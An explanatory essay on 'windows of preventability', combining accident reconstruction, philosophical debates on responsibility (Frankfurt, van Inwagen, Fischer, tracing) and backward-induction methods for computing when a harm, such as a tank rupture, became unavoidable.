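# Windows of Preventability: When a Harm Could Still Have Been Averted, and What That Means for Blame and Oversight

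## What a window of preventability is

A window of preventability is the period in which an agent could still have averted a given harm. People who review accidents, such as safety inspectors, courts, hospital committees and engineers reading the log of a failed AI agent, try to identify the moments when a person or system could still have stopped the harm. Moral philosophers, lawyers, accident investigators and computer scientists all work on this question, mostly under other names, and the phrase is not a settled term in any of their fields.

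Medicine often sorts harm to patients into "preventable" and "inevitable" without recording when it could have been prevented. *Preventable harm* (2019), an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, discusses this practice and cites an estimate by Panagioti and colleagues that about 12% of patients suffer some harm from their care, around half of it preventable. The two categories are good enough for counting harms but too coarse for judging a single case, because most harms were preventable at some time and inevitable later, and the categories don't show when that changed.

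Analysts of road collisions work backward from the point of impact, as Marc Green describes in *A Crash Course In Collisions*. They place the vehicles where they were half a second before impact, then a second, then a second and a half, to find out what information the driver had at each moment. An analyst can find the window of preventability by also asking, at each position, whether the driver could still have avoided the collision.

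### Harm, agent, action and policy

For this purpose, a harm is a specific bad outcome, and it should be defined very precisely. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) contains a dilemma in which six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. The question "Could the agent have prevented the deaths?" has no good answer, because the agent could not have saved five of the people but had a 0.8 chance of saving the sixth.

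Whether a harm counts as preventable can also depend on whether its description includes the date. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022), a paper on assigning blame to agents that act over many steps, describes a forest that even careful campers will eventually burn down. Careless camping is still blameworthy because it makes the fire happen sooner. A reviewer who recorded the harm as "the forest burns at some point" would conclude that no camper could have averted it.

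Philosophers dispute whether harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. On a simple version of that view, Alice harms Bob by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) avoids this result by measuring harm against a default action. If the default is that Alice gives Bob nothing, she doesn't harm him by keeping the clubs. The choice of definition makes little difference for crashes and explosions, but it matters when the supposed harm is not receiving a benefit. Without a default, everyone who could have given the benefit would have a window for "preventing" that harm.

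An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company, or a program that controls a plant. Waiting counts as an action. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation it might face, such as "order a shutdown after two high readings in a row". Policies matter because a single action seldom averts a harm. Braking, for example, helps only if the driver keeps braking, so whether a crash is still avoidable at a given moment depends on everything the driver could do from then on.

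### Active and latent failures

Windows of preventability can be hard to find because many accidents begin long before the damage, not with an obvious mistake a few seconds earlier. The psychologist James Reason gave accident investigators their standard terms for this. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) defines active failures as errors and violations with an immediate adverse effect, usually committed by people at the front line, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger. They tend to come from people far from the scene, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

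Reason uses "latent failure" to mean the decision or action itself. This report uses it to mean the resulting fault, which is present but has not yet shown up in an accident or an obvious signal, because that definition is more useful for finding windows.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge harbour with its bow doors open, an active failure by the crew. Before the ship sailed, the crew was already overworked and short-staffed, and management was pressing it to keep to a tight schedule at Dover. In Reason's summary, the official inquiry treated the people on the spot as having inherited defects that others had created.

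The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, reviewed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983–84 and identified 387 root causes. Reason put the share initiated by operators at only about 8%. This figure is rough, because it seems to be the 16% of human performance problems that were failures to follow procedures, recalculated as a share of all root causes. Two other studies he cites also gave maintenance errors a major role, and the largest group of these errors was simple omissions.

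When a failure is latent, there is more time in which someone could have stepped in, but nobody has a reason to do so. A single window can't describe that situation, so it helps to use three separate windows.

### Physical, informed and usable windows

The physical window consists of the times when some available action still had at least a specified chance of averting the harm, regardless of what the agent knew. The reviewer has to state that minimum chance, since a window for at least a 50% chance will usually be shorter than one for at least a 5% chance.

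The informed window is the part of the physical window in which the agent had, or should have had, sufficient grounds to act. The usable window is the part of the informed window that is left after subtracting the time the agent needs to notice, decide and act.

Forensic engineers routinely do this kind of calculation. According to James Green's *Forensic Engineering Analysis of Total Reaction Time* (2003), a driver can avoid an impact only if perception-reaction time plus the time to brake or swerve is less than the total time available. The same calculation works with distances. Green estimates that the bodily reaction takes 0.75 to 1.5 seconds after a person recognises the danger.

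One of his cases shows how the three windows can differ in length. A motorcyclist fleeing the police at 90 mph hit a trailer that was backing into a driveway. Observers using low-beam headlights could make out the trailer from 1,150 feet, and the motorcycle needed 390 feet to stop. Between those two distances, the rider had grounds to brake and braking would still have worked, so the informed window was 760 feet. He would have covered about 198 feet while reacting, which leaves a usable window of about 560 feet, or a little over four seconds at that speed. The physical window was longer than either, because a rider who already knew about the trailer could have braked before it came into view.

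In another case, a truck travelling at 40 mph at night struck two people on one bicycle, who wore black and had no lights. The truck needed 140 feet to stop after the driver hit the brakes, or between 184 and 228 feet including reaction time. James Green re-enacted the approach with a dummy and five test drivers, and took 78 feet as the distance at which a driver could recognise the cyclists. There had been a physical window, because braking further up the road would have prevented the collision. But by the time the driver had any reason to brake, it was too late to prevent it, so the informed window was empty and therefore the usable window was too.

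The window was empty, at least for braking. All five test drivers either hit the dummy or swerved and barely missed it, so steering had some chance of working even at that distance. He concluded from the stopping distances alone that the driver could not have avoided the accident. Whether a window is empty can depend on which actions the reviewer considered.

The same crash can also leave different agents with different windows. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an automated car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and will hit it within 8 seconds. The software could alert the driver, Bob, but the time allowed for him to react is 10 seconds. It steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is hurt. He complains that if the car had alerted him, he would have found a better option, such as swerving into the oncoming lane and back. The physical window was open, since the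 software had time to steer away. If Bob needed the full 10 seconds, he had no usable window, so he is in effect claiming that he would have reacted faster.

### Why the two ends differ

The closing end of the physical window is the point of no return: the first time from which the chance of averting the harm stays at or below a stated small level. Finding it may take a lot of calculation, but it depends on facts about the world and on nothing in the agent's mind. Spitzhüttl and Liers, in *Calculation of the Point of No Return (PONR) from Real-World Accidents*, are firm about this for cars. They set the small level at zero, and they tie the point to physical limits, mainly the grip between tyre and road, and neither to the driver's reactions nor to any safety system. An attentive driver and a sleeping one, in identical cars on the same road, pass it at the same moment. (The driver may still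 be able to make the crash less severe afterwards. That would be a different harm with a different window.)

They also report that an emergency manoeuvre in the last second before impact could have avoided most reconstructed collisions. But drivers can take up to 1.5 seconds to react, so the final stretch of the physical window is often useless to a driver who has not already begun to react.

No comparable fact determines when the window opens. The truck driver could have prevented the collision by taking another road or calling in sick that morning, and the truck's manufacturer could have prevented it by never building the truck. Open Textbooks' *Causation* (2016) explains that virtually any cause of an injury has an earlier cause. The "but for" test (would the injury have happened but for the defendant's conduct?) therefore counts far too many things as causes, so courts also require proximate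 cause, which excludes causes that are too remote. Accident investigators face the same problem. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, observed that identifying causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic stop-rule, a decision about when to end the analysis. If the analysts behind the nuclear figures had stopped looking sooner, they would presumably have traced more of the root causes to operators.

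If physical possibility were the only limit, then, the window would extend back more or less indefinitely. For the window to be relevant to blame, which on a common view requires that the agent could have avoided the harm, its start has to depend on what the agent knew or had a duty to find out. *Responsibility and blame* covers the knowledge part. It makes blame depend on what the agent had reason to believe before acting, so an agent with no reason to expect an outcome is not to blame for it, even if the action caused it.

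The definition of the informed window includes the words "or should have had" because judging agents only by their own beliefs would excuse too many people. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* describes a man who drinks several bottles of beer, goes for a drive and runs over a pedestrian. He may sincerely have thought an accident unlikely, but he clearly shouldn't be judged by that estimate. The wording matters most for people whose job is to look for problems. An inspector who stays at home has no evidence of a fault, but that lack of evidence doesn't excuse him.

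How much duty to include is a matter of judgement, and some of that judgement is built into measurements that look neutral. After an Uber automated test car with a human supervisor killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, police wanted to know how far away she would have been visible. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* describes the test. A driver, told to forget what he had heard about the collision, approached a pedestrian at five miles per hour and stopped on seeing him. With the pedestrian standing at the edge of the travel lane, this gave a sight distance of about 812 feet. The method is usually called "first point of possible perception". A driver going that slowly in a test about a pedestrian's death will be looking for pedestrians, so the figure marks the earliest moment at which anybody could have had grounds to act. An ordinary driver at normal speed would probably have had them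 later.

For latent failures, the duty is mostly to look for faults, because the accident itself may be unforeseeable. Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee all the local triggers, but that people with enough access to and knowledge of the system could assess the dormant faults in advance. He admitted that the concept of latent failures would be of little value if they could be discovered only after the accident.

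### The tank with the stuck valve

A small invented case has all of these difficulties in it. A tank holds fluid under pressure, and a relief valve is supposed to let some of it out when the pressure climbs too high. Time runs in numbered steps. The valve is stuck from step 2, and the tank ruptures at step 10. A supervisor can order a shutdown, which takes time to work:

| Step at which the supervisor orders the shutdown | Chance that it prevents the rupture |
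|---|---|
| 5 or earlier | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.40 |
| 8 or later | 0 |

The supervisor cannot see the valve, only a noisy sensor that sometimes reads high when nothing is wrong and sometimes reads normal when there is a fault. The supervisor orders the shutdown at step 8. A technician had earlier skipped an inspection that would have found the fault.

No shutdown ordered at steps 8 or 9 could have saved the tank, so a reviewer would be wrong to blame the supervisor for not doing more then. A reviewer might make this mistake because the late order is the most visible event in the log and comes two steps before the rupture.

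The opposite error is to notice this, call the rupture unavoidable and stop investigating, overlooking the earlier moments when someone could have prevented it. A shutdown at step 6 would probably have worked, although it is not yet clear whether the sensor had given the supervisor enough reason to order one. The inspection that the technician skipped was another chance to prevent the rupture, because it would have found the fault in this valve. In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, a catastrophic action may come several steps before its effect, and doing everything right in between does not reduce the blame for it. In the same paper, however, a habitually reckless driver who has an accident on a day of careful driving should not incur blame for that accident. Likewise, a habit of skipping other inspections would not be relevant to the technician's blame for this rupture.

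## Why blame is tied to what could have been avoided

Few people would blame the tank supervisor for doing nothing more at steps 8 and 9, when it was already too late, but philosophers have disputed the principle behind that judgment since 1969.

When people say "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice", they are appealing to the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for doing something only if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) opens with a list of such excuses and interprets them this way. Much of the interest in the principle comes from the debate about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If determinism meant that nobody could ever have done otherwise, the principle would imply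 that nobody is responsible for anything. A reviewer of accidents can set that worry aside, because it would excuse everyone equally, and still use the principle to tell one ordinary case from another.

### From acts to outcomes

The principle of alternative possibilities concerns what a person does, and at step 9 the supervisor could have pressed the shutdown button, phoned the plant manager or left the room. By that principle alone, she has no excuse. But none of the acts open to her would have saved the tank, so her excuse must be based on a principle about outcomes.

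The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in his 1978 article *Ability and Responsibility* that someone is morally responsible for a fact only if that person could at some time have acted so that it would not have been a fact. His critic John Martin Fischer calls this the principle of possible prevention in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will* (1998).

Suppose the tank ruptured at step 10. The supervisor is responsible for the rupture only if, at some time, she could have done something that would have prevented it. Those times make up her physical window, so if the window was empty, she is not responsible. Even if it was not empty, she may still be blameless, for instance because she had no reason to act.

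This result is weaker than the claim that blame belongs inside the window. The supervisor did have a physical window, up to step 7, so the principle still allows that she is to blame for the rupture because of something she failed to do at step 9. To rule that out, we need a premise about fault, such as van Inwagen's (2025) in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that if something is a person's fault, there is something the person should have done and did not do. He adds that a person should do something only if she is able to do it, and argues for this from the nature of advice. Suppose Henry has promised to feed a friend's cat, is then invited to Camp David, and asks what he should do. "Feed the cat" is the right answer only if Henry is able to feed the cat. Likewise, if a man with a couple of hundred dollars wants to take his date to dinner tonight, nobody could sensibly advise a restaurant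 in Paris.

At step 9, "save the tank" is advice of the Paris kind. If the supervisor can be at fault for the rupture only by failing to do something that would have averted it, any such failure must have come at step 7 or earlier. That condition is slightly stronger than what van Inwagen defends, and some of the cases below give some reason to doubt it.

He also warns that "could have" is ambiguous. "You could have ended my career" may mean that your careless remark nearly ended it, or that you had the power to end it and held back. The same ambiguity can arise in accident reports. "The operator could have caught the fault" might mean that a lucky glance would have caught it, or that catching it was within the operator's power. Only the second sense matters for blame.

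In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, a theoretical computer science paper, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as counterfactually responsible for an outcome only if the agent had a strategy guaranteed to prevent it, whatever the other agents did. (They present this as a reading of "Frankfurt's definition" of responsibility, although Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in order to reject it.) If we treated chance as one more agent, the tank supervisor would never be responsible for the rupture, because even the earliest shutdown has only a 0.95 probability of working. That seems far too lenient, which is a good reason to define the physical window by a stated chance of preventing the harm.

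### Frankfurt's counterexample

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) starts with cases in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and does it. If the threat frightened Jones so much that he forgot his earlier decision, he is not responsible for the act. If he acted only on that decision, but would otherwise have given in to the threat, he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even though he could not have avoided the act.

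A defender of the principle can object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to interfere. Black watches Jones, and if Jones seems about to decide otherwise, Black will force the decision he wants by hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems fully responsible for what he did.

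Frankfurt argues that Jones's lack of alternatives had nothing to do with why he acted. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt thinks that when we accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, we assume the speaker is telling us why he acted. He would therefore replace the principle with a narrower one: a person is not responsible for an act he performed only because he could not have done otherwise.

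*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes one reply to Frankfurt, the "flicker of freedom" response. Black needs some prior sign of what Jones is going to decide, and the response holds that Jones kept a thin alternative because he could at least have given that sign. But Frankfurt suggests that the sign might be a twitch of the face, which seems a poor basis for responsibility. Answering a related argument in *Responsibility and Failure*, Fischer (1986) objects that responsibility is tied to deliberate control, and that the mere possibility of some other event doesn't amount to control. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Kadri Vihvelin contends that anyone persuaded by Frankfurt's stories has fallen for a bad argument, though she shares his view that responsibility is compatible with determinism.

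Van Inwagen concedes that Frankfurt's method works against the principle of alternative possibilities, but denies that it works against his own argument about fault. In his example, Henry goes to Camp David and leaves the cat to starve, and a neurosurgeon would have changed Henry's mind had he decided to stay. The surgeon never has to act. Van Inwagen answers that with the surgeon in place, Henry was unable to stay, so it is no longer true that he should have stayed. This is consistent, but it has an implausible consequence. Henry behaves in the same way and for the same reasons with or without the surgeon, yet if he was never able to act otherwise, a stranger's unused plan is enough to make the cat's death not his fault.

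Fischer attacks the principle of possible prevention with a case that does not involve a neurosurgeon. Sam and Jack each want to kill the mayor, and neither knows that the other exists. They fire at the same moment, both bullets hit, and either would have been fatal. Neither man could have stopped the other. By the principle of possible prevention, Sam is not responsible for the fact that the mayor was killed, because the mayor would have died whatever Sam did. The same goes for Jack, so nobody is responsible for that fact. Fischer finds this conclusion highly implausible.

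A defender can reply that Sam is responsible for shooting the mayor and for the particular way the mayor died. The dispute is then partly about how to describe the harm, like the question of whether a careless camper made the forest burn or only made it burn sooner. Fischer makes a related distinction, holding that Sam is responsible for the simple fact that the mayor was killed but not for the fact that the mayor had to die one way or another. He thinks the principle of possible prevention looks attractive because people confuse these two facts, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument.

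I think the case of the two assassins is the strongest objection to a strict reading of the window, because harms with several sufficient causes also happen in real life.

 It shows that someone who actively brings about a harm may share the blame for it even though it would have happened anyway.

### The bystander and the sharks

Sam and Jones both acted, whereas most oversight failures are failures to act, such as a supervisor not ordering a shutdown or a technician not inspecting a valve. In these cases, it is much harder to argue that someone can be to blame for what they could not have avoided.

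In *Responsibility and Failure*, Fischer gave an early version of a case that he and Mark Ravizza later made standard. A man walking along a beach sees a child struggling in the water. He believes he could easily save the child but can't be bothered, so he walks on, and the child drowns. Unknown to him, sharks in the water between them would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds that the man is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child, because he could not have done so.

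He contrasts this with a man who rescues a child while scientists stand ready to make him do it, through a device in his brain, if he hesitates. They never use the device. The rescuer deserves praise even though he could not have avoided the rescue, whereas the idle bystander isn't responsible for failing to do something he could not have done. Fischer concluded that people are responsible for an omission only if they could have done the omitted thing, but can be responsible for an action even if they could not have refrained from it. Philosophers call this the asymmetry thesis.

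A variant called Sloth is more like the tank case. There are no sharks, but the child is so close to drowning that it dies one second after the man decides to walk on. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, again denies that the man is responsible for failing to save the child. A supervisor who ignores the tank at step 9 is in the same position, since a rescue could no longer succeed.

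The obvious explanation for the asymmetry is causal, but it is disputed. Sam's bullet enters the mayor's body whether or not Jack fires. The bystander does nothing to the child. He seems connected with the death because the child would have lived if he had acted, and the sharks remove that connection. *Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* argues against the proposal that a causal difference separates the action cases from the omission cases.

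Frankfurt also rejected the asymmetry. He agreed that the bystander is not responsible for the drowning, but disagreed about why. In a 1994 reply to Fischer and Ravizza, he replaced the obstacle in the water with a psychological one. If the bystander had even begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven out the thought. He never considered it, so the desire never arose. He still could not have saved the child, but in this version he does seem responsible for the death.

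Alison McIntyre made the same point with a forest ranger who decides, out of laziness, not to light a backfire that would stop a forest fire. In one version, the ranger would have failed anyway because his fuel has leaked away and his matches are wet. In the other, the fuel and matches are fine, but opponents of fire prevention have hired a neurologist to block any decision to light the backfire, and the neurologist never has to act. As Fischer reports, McIntyre blames the ranger for the spread of the fire only in the second version, because there he would have succeeded if he had decided to try. Randolph Clarke considered a babysitter who forgets to turn up and proposed a similar test, which is whether the person would have done the thing if she had intended to and had tried.

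These cases led Fischer to replace the asymmetry with an account that distinguishes two kinds of control. A driver who steers his car to the right has guidance control. If he can also steer it left, he has regulative control as well. Fischer ties responsibility to guidance control, for both actions and omissions.

He applies the idea to outcomes by examining the actual sequence of events. The process that led to the agent's bodily movement must have been able to respond to reasons, and the outcome must have been sensitive to how the agent moved. He leaves out an intervener who never acted, since the intervener is not part of that sequence, but includes sharks and wet matches because they lie on the path from the agent's movements to the outcome.

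Van Inwagen describes a man who is supposed to take serum upriver to a village with plague. He gets drunk and misses the only boat, which soon hits a rock and sinks. Hundreds of villagers die. Fischer agrees with van Inwagen that the man is not responsible for the deaths, because the serum would not have arrived whatever he did. But Fischer would hold him responsible if the boat had reached the village safely and someone had stood ready to make sure he got drunk, but had not needed to step in.

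Other critics attack the asymmetry thesis more directly. Taylor Cyr, in *Moral responsibility for actions and omissions*, argues that it leads to a contradiction when an omission is identical to an action. Suppose a guard's standing still is the same event as his failing to walk to the alarm, and he could not have done otherwise. The thesis would allow him to be responsible for the event as an action but not as an omission. *Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* (2021) offers a further argument against the thesis that makes no assumption about what omissions are. The problem also arises in practice, because a report could describe an operator who clicks "approve" on a dangerous command as either acting or failing to object.

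However, this dispute makes little difference to the case of the supervisor at step 9. Van Inwagen would excuse her from blame for what she failed to do then, because she was unable to save the tank. Clarke and McIntyre would agree, because an attempt would have failed, and so would Fischer, because the rupture no longer depended on how she moved. Even Frankfurt accepts the verdict on the bystander. The philosophers who deny that blame always requires an alternative still do not blame someone for the outcome when an honest attempt would have been useless.

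Van Inwagen's view and Clarke's test differ when something would have kept a person from deciding to act. Suppose the supervisor would have frozen in panic at the sight of a high reading at step 5, but never looked at the screen because she was reading a magazine. On van Inwagen's view, if she would have been unable to act at any step, the rupture is not her fault. Clarke's test suggests that it is, because a shutdown would probably have worked if she had intended to order one. Clarke's test seems right here, since her panic never occurred and so doesn't explain why the tank ruptured. If she had looked and then frozen, the panic would explain her failure to act, and even Frankfurt's narrower principle would excuse her.

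### Failing to try and failing to prevent

The bystander can still be blamed for walking past a child he thought was drowning. Fischer describes a similar case in which Smith watches a mugging from his window and decides not to call the police, unaware that someone has cut his telephone line. "Failing to call" can mean failing to dial or failing to reach the police. Smith could have dialled, so he is responsible for not dialling, but he could not have reached the police.

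Fischer then compares him with a second Smith whose telephone works. This man is responsible for more, because he could have reached the police. Yet Fischer thinks the two men are equally blameworthy, since they had the same motives and made the same choice. Something like the state of a telephone line can therefore affect what a person is responsible for without affecting how much blame the person deserves.

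Fischer says the same of two truck drivers who drink too much and run a stop sign equally recklessly. One of them hits and kills a pedestrian who happens to be crossing. Only that driver is responsible for running someone over, but Fischer would ideally have both pay equally into a fund for the victim. Many people, and most legal systems, treat the driver who kills more harshly. A reviewer can consider the harm and the careless act as separate charges without settling that disagreement.

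A charge of carelessness and a charge of causing harm need separate evidence. In James Green's case of the truck and the unlit bicycle, the driver had no usable window for braking. If he had also been reading a message on his phone, he would be to blame for reading it, and a company or court might punish him for that alone. But his reading would not make the collision his fault if neither braking nor swerving could have averted it once the cyclists became visible. A reviewer who concluded that he caused the deaths because he was careless would not have asked whether a careful driver would have done any better.

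The opposite mistake is to conclude that nobody behaved badly because nobody could still have prevented the harm. Someone who ignores a warning after the point of no return, without knowing that it has passed, shows the same negligence that could cause harm next time. To prevent future accidents, that failure may deserve as much attention as one that caused a death.

Responsibility can also be wider than blame. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, defends a limited form of responsibility for bad outcomes that were not the person's fault. Someone could accept this and still deny that such a person deserves blame. Showing that a person or company had no chance to prevent a harm therefore counts against blaming them for it, but they might still owe something to the victims.

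### Agents who close their own window

Unlike the people in the earlier cases, a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian may have closed the window for preventing the death himself. The driver may have been too slow to brake in time when the pedestrian stepped into the road, but hardly anyone would accept this as an excuse. The usual justification, called tracing, is that we can blame him for the death because he chose to drink before driving while he was still in control.

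In one such case from van Inwagen, a dispatcher sends an ambulance driver to 778 Dowling Street. The driver repeats the address correctly, then races to 78 Downing Street, and the patient dies. A blood test shows so much methamphetamine that, according to the examining physician, the driver couldn't have remembered an unfamiliar address for more than two minutes. He took the drug voluntarily and knew how it affected his thinking. At the time of the drive he was almost certainly unable to get to the right address, but van Inwagen expects readers to hold him responsible for not getting there.

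The driver is therefore a counterexample to any principle that requires an alternative at the moment of the failure, but not to the principle of possible prevention, which requires only that the agent was once able to prevent the outcome. That principle already includes a tracing clause. *Omissions, Moral Luck, and Minding the Epistemic Gap* draws the same distinction. It denies only that an agent can be *directly* responsible for omitting something she was unable to do, which leaves room for indirect responsibility through an earlier choice.

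An earlier choice can make someone blameworthy for a later failure only if it helped cause that failure. In one of Frankfurt's threat examples, Jones has already decided to do something when a threat terrifies him into doing it. Frankfurt allows that Jones may be fully responsible for the decision, but not for the act, because the decision played no part in producing it. Likewise, if a supervisor came to work intending to ignore the sensor, and a gas leak then knocked her unconscious, her intention does not make her blameworthy for the rupture.

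Now change the tank example. At step 1 the supervisor, tired of false alarms, mutes the sensor. The valve sticks at step 2, she never sees a reading, and she never orders a shutdown. Her excuse is not the same as the ambulance driver's. At step 5 she was perfectly able to order a shutdown, and it would have worked with probability 0.95, so her physical window was open. She had no reading that gave her a reason to do it. Muting the sensor left the physical window as it was and took away the evidence on which an informed window would normally depend. (Whether the window stayed open because she should have known is a further matter.)

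Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* introduced the term "benighting act" for choices like this. A benighting act is an earlier act or omission by which a person makes her own knowledge worse, or fails to improve it when she should. She then does something wrong without realising it. In Smith's example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight, because he has not kept up with the medical journals that would have warned him. Muting the sensor and skipping the inspection are both benighting acts. Smith asked whether the person is to blame for the later wrong as well, or only for having made herself ignorant.

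Manuel Vargas objected to tracing in his 2005 article *The Trouble with Tracing*. For tracing to justify blame for a later harm, the harm should have been reasonably foreseeable when the person made the earlier choice, and often it was not. His best-known example is Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately makes himself obnoxious because it seems to impress girls. Years later, still obnoxious and now a manager, he cruelly lays off some employees, which no teenager could have foreseen. The objection also bears on van Inwagen's suggestion that a person's fault may go back to things he did as an adolescent, if they made him unable to resist certain temptations.

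Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas asks for too much detail. Young Jeff could not foresee the layoffs, but he could be expected to see that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. On their view, foreseeing the general kind of harm can be enough.

The muted sensor is an easy case for this reply. At step 1 the valve was still working, so the supervisor could not have foreseen that it would stick at step 2. But anyone who mutes a pressure sensor can foresee missing a warning about pressure. The reply is weaker when the link is less specific. Suppose she never muted this sensor, but had learned to distrust alarms in her first job, where most of them were false. "Distrusting alarms may someday lead to harm" is true and foreseeable, but so vague that it would also cover many sensible people. Fischer and Tognazzini's answer needs some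 limit on how generally the foreseeable harm may be described, because the more general the description, the further back a reviewer can push the blame.

Plain forgetting is also hard to explain by tracing. In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless discuss people who leave a dog in a hot car or forget to buy something they promised to pick up. Such people seem to lack both awareness and control when the failure occurs, yet by common sense many of them are to blame. Nelkin and Rickless offer a new version of tracing to account for this. But in some of these cases, there is no obvious equivalent of pressing the mute button. A supervisor who forgets to look at a screen may have made no careless earlier choice to which blame could be traced.

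### The earlier choice has its own window

If tracing works, blame for the rupture moves to the muting at step 1 when the supervisor pleads ignorance at step 5. (The old legal rule of last clear chance instead favors blaming whoever could have acted last.) The reviewer then has to ask the usual questions about the muting, namely whether a different choice could still have averted the harm and whether the supervisor had grounds to make it.

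The window for this choice stayed open after she pressed the button, because she could have turned the sensor back on. If one reading would have been enough and would have arrived one step later, unmuting the sensor at step 4 would have let her order a shutdown at step 5, with a 0.95 chance of success. Unmuting it at step 5 would have given her a 0.80 chance, and at step 6 a 0.40 chance. Step 7 would have been too late, because the shutdown would have come at step 8. Muting the sensor began a failure that she could have corrected for several steps, at least while she remembered that it was off.

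It would be double counting to blame her for the muting and then, just as heavily, for each later step where she failed to act on readings she never saw. The muting did its damage through those failures. Separate blame for a later step makes sense only if she had some other reason to act, such as a colleague reporting a strange noise at step 4.

The earlier choice must also have made a difference. Suppose the sensor's memory shows that it read normal until step 8, despite the fault. Leaving it on would then not have warned her in time, and she would be like the man who got drunk and missed a boat that sank anyway. Muting it was careless but did not cause the loss of the tank. If instead the memory shows high readings at steps 3 and 4, a supervisor who followed the policy "order a shutdown after two high readings in a row" would have had a 0.95 chance of saving the tank. In that case she is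 to blame for the rupture as well as for the muting, even though her conduct at step 1 was the same in both versions.

Supervisors of AI agents face a related problem even when they mute nothing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each action would defeat much of the purpose of having the secretary, and periodically reviewing the overall pattern would be too coarse. The paper proposes that she set rules beforehand, including when the agent must refer a decision to her, and revise them after inspecting what it did.

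They would then hold her answerable for what goes wrong, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This demands more of her than tracing does, since tracing requires an earlier choice that was blameworthy. But being answerable in their sense means owing an account of one's reasons, which she could owe without deserving blame. To blame her for a harmful email, a reviewer would still need to show that a better rule was available when she wrote the old one or last revised it, that it would probably have stopped the email, and that she had reason to adopt it by then.

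## How to compute the point of no return

To find out when a harm became unavoidable, a reviewer has to work out what the agent could still have achieved at each moment. This is a calculation if the reviewer has a model of the system, meaning a list of the states it can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, and what may follow each action. Assume for now that everyone also knows which state the system is in. (The tank supervisor doesn't, but that affects her informed window and not her physical one.)

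### Working backwards from the harm

In a simpler version of the tank, a shutdown ordered at step 7 or earlier always works and a later one never does. The reviewer starts a set with the harmful state, the rupture at step 10, and keeps adding states from which all of the supervisor's actions end in harm until there are none left to add. At step 9, with no shutdown under way, the tank ruptures whether she orders one or waits, so that state joins the set. Step 8 joins for the same reason. Step 7 stays out because a shutdown ordered then saves the tank, and the earlier steps stay out because she can always wait until step 7 and order it then. The point of no return is the moment when the run enters the set, here step 8.

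Working backwards is faster because a system usually has far more routes through it than states. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, treat the problem as a "safety game" between two players. Safe tries to keep the system out of the bad states, and Reach tries to drive it into them. Working backwards from the bad states builds up the set of states from which Reach can force the harm. A state where Reach moves next joins this set if any of Reach's moves leads into the set. The remaining states are Safe's winning region, where Safe can avoid the harm whatever Reach does. Computing this region takes time linear in the number of states and transitions.

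The winning region is the right tool for a designer who wants a guarantee. When used to judge someone afterwards, it has the same flaw as Jiang and Naumov's test, because it treats chance as an opponent. Suppose a car is sliding on ice towards a crossing and will stop in time only if the ice ends soon. The car is already outside the winning region, even though it may well stop in time.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses three grades instead of two. A history (the sequence of moves so far) is winning if the agent can still guarantee the desired result, losing if the agent can no longer get it, and pending otherwise. The driver on the ice has a pending history. If a harm counts as preventable while there is any chance of rescue, the point of no return is the moment the history becomes losing. The reviewer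 needs probabilities to assess the pending stretch before that, which may be most of the run.

### Adding chance

Let $U_t(s)$ be the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state $s$ at step $t$. In a harmful state, $U = 1$. If the run has ended safely, $U = 0$. In every other state,

$$U_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U_{t+1}(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For each action, the reviewer takes every state that might come next, multiplies its value of $U$ by its probability, and adds up the results. The action with the smallest total is the safest, and its total becomes the value for the current state. Since the values for step $t$ depend on those for step $t+1$, the reviewer again starts at the end. If every probability is 0 or 1, this gives the same answer as the yes-or-no method.

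This quantity is standard in the automated checking of systems that involve chance. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the lowest and highest probability of reaching a set of states within a given number of steps. It also defines versions for when the agent has already chosen its next action and for when only certain policies are considered.

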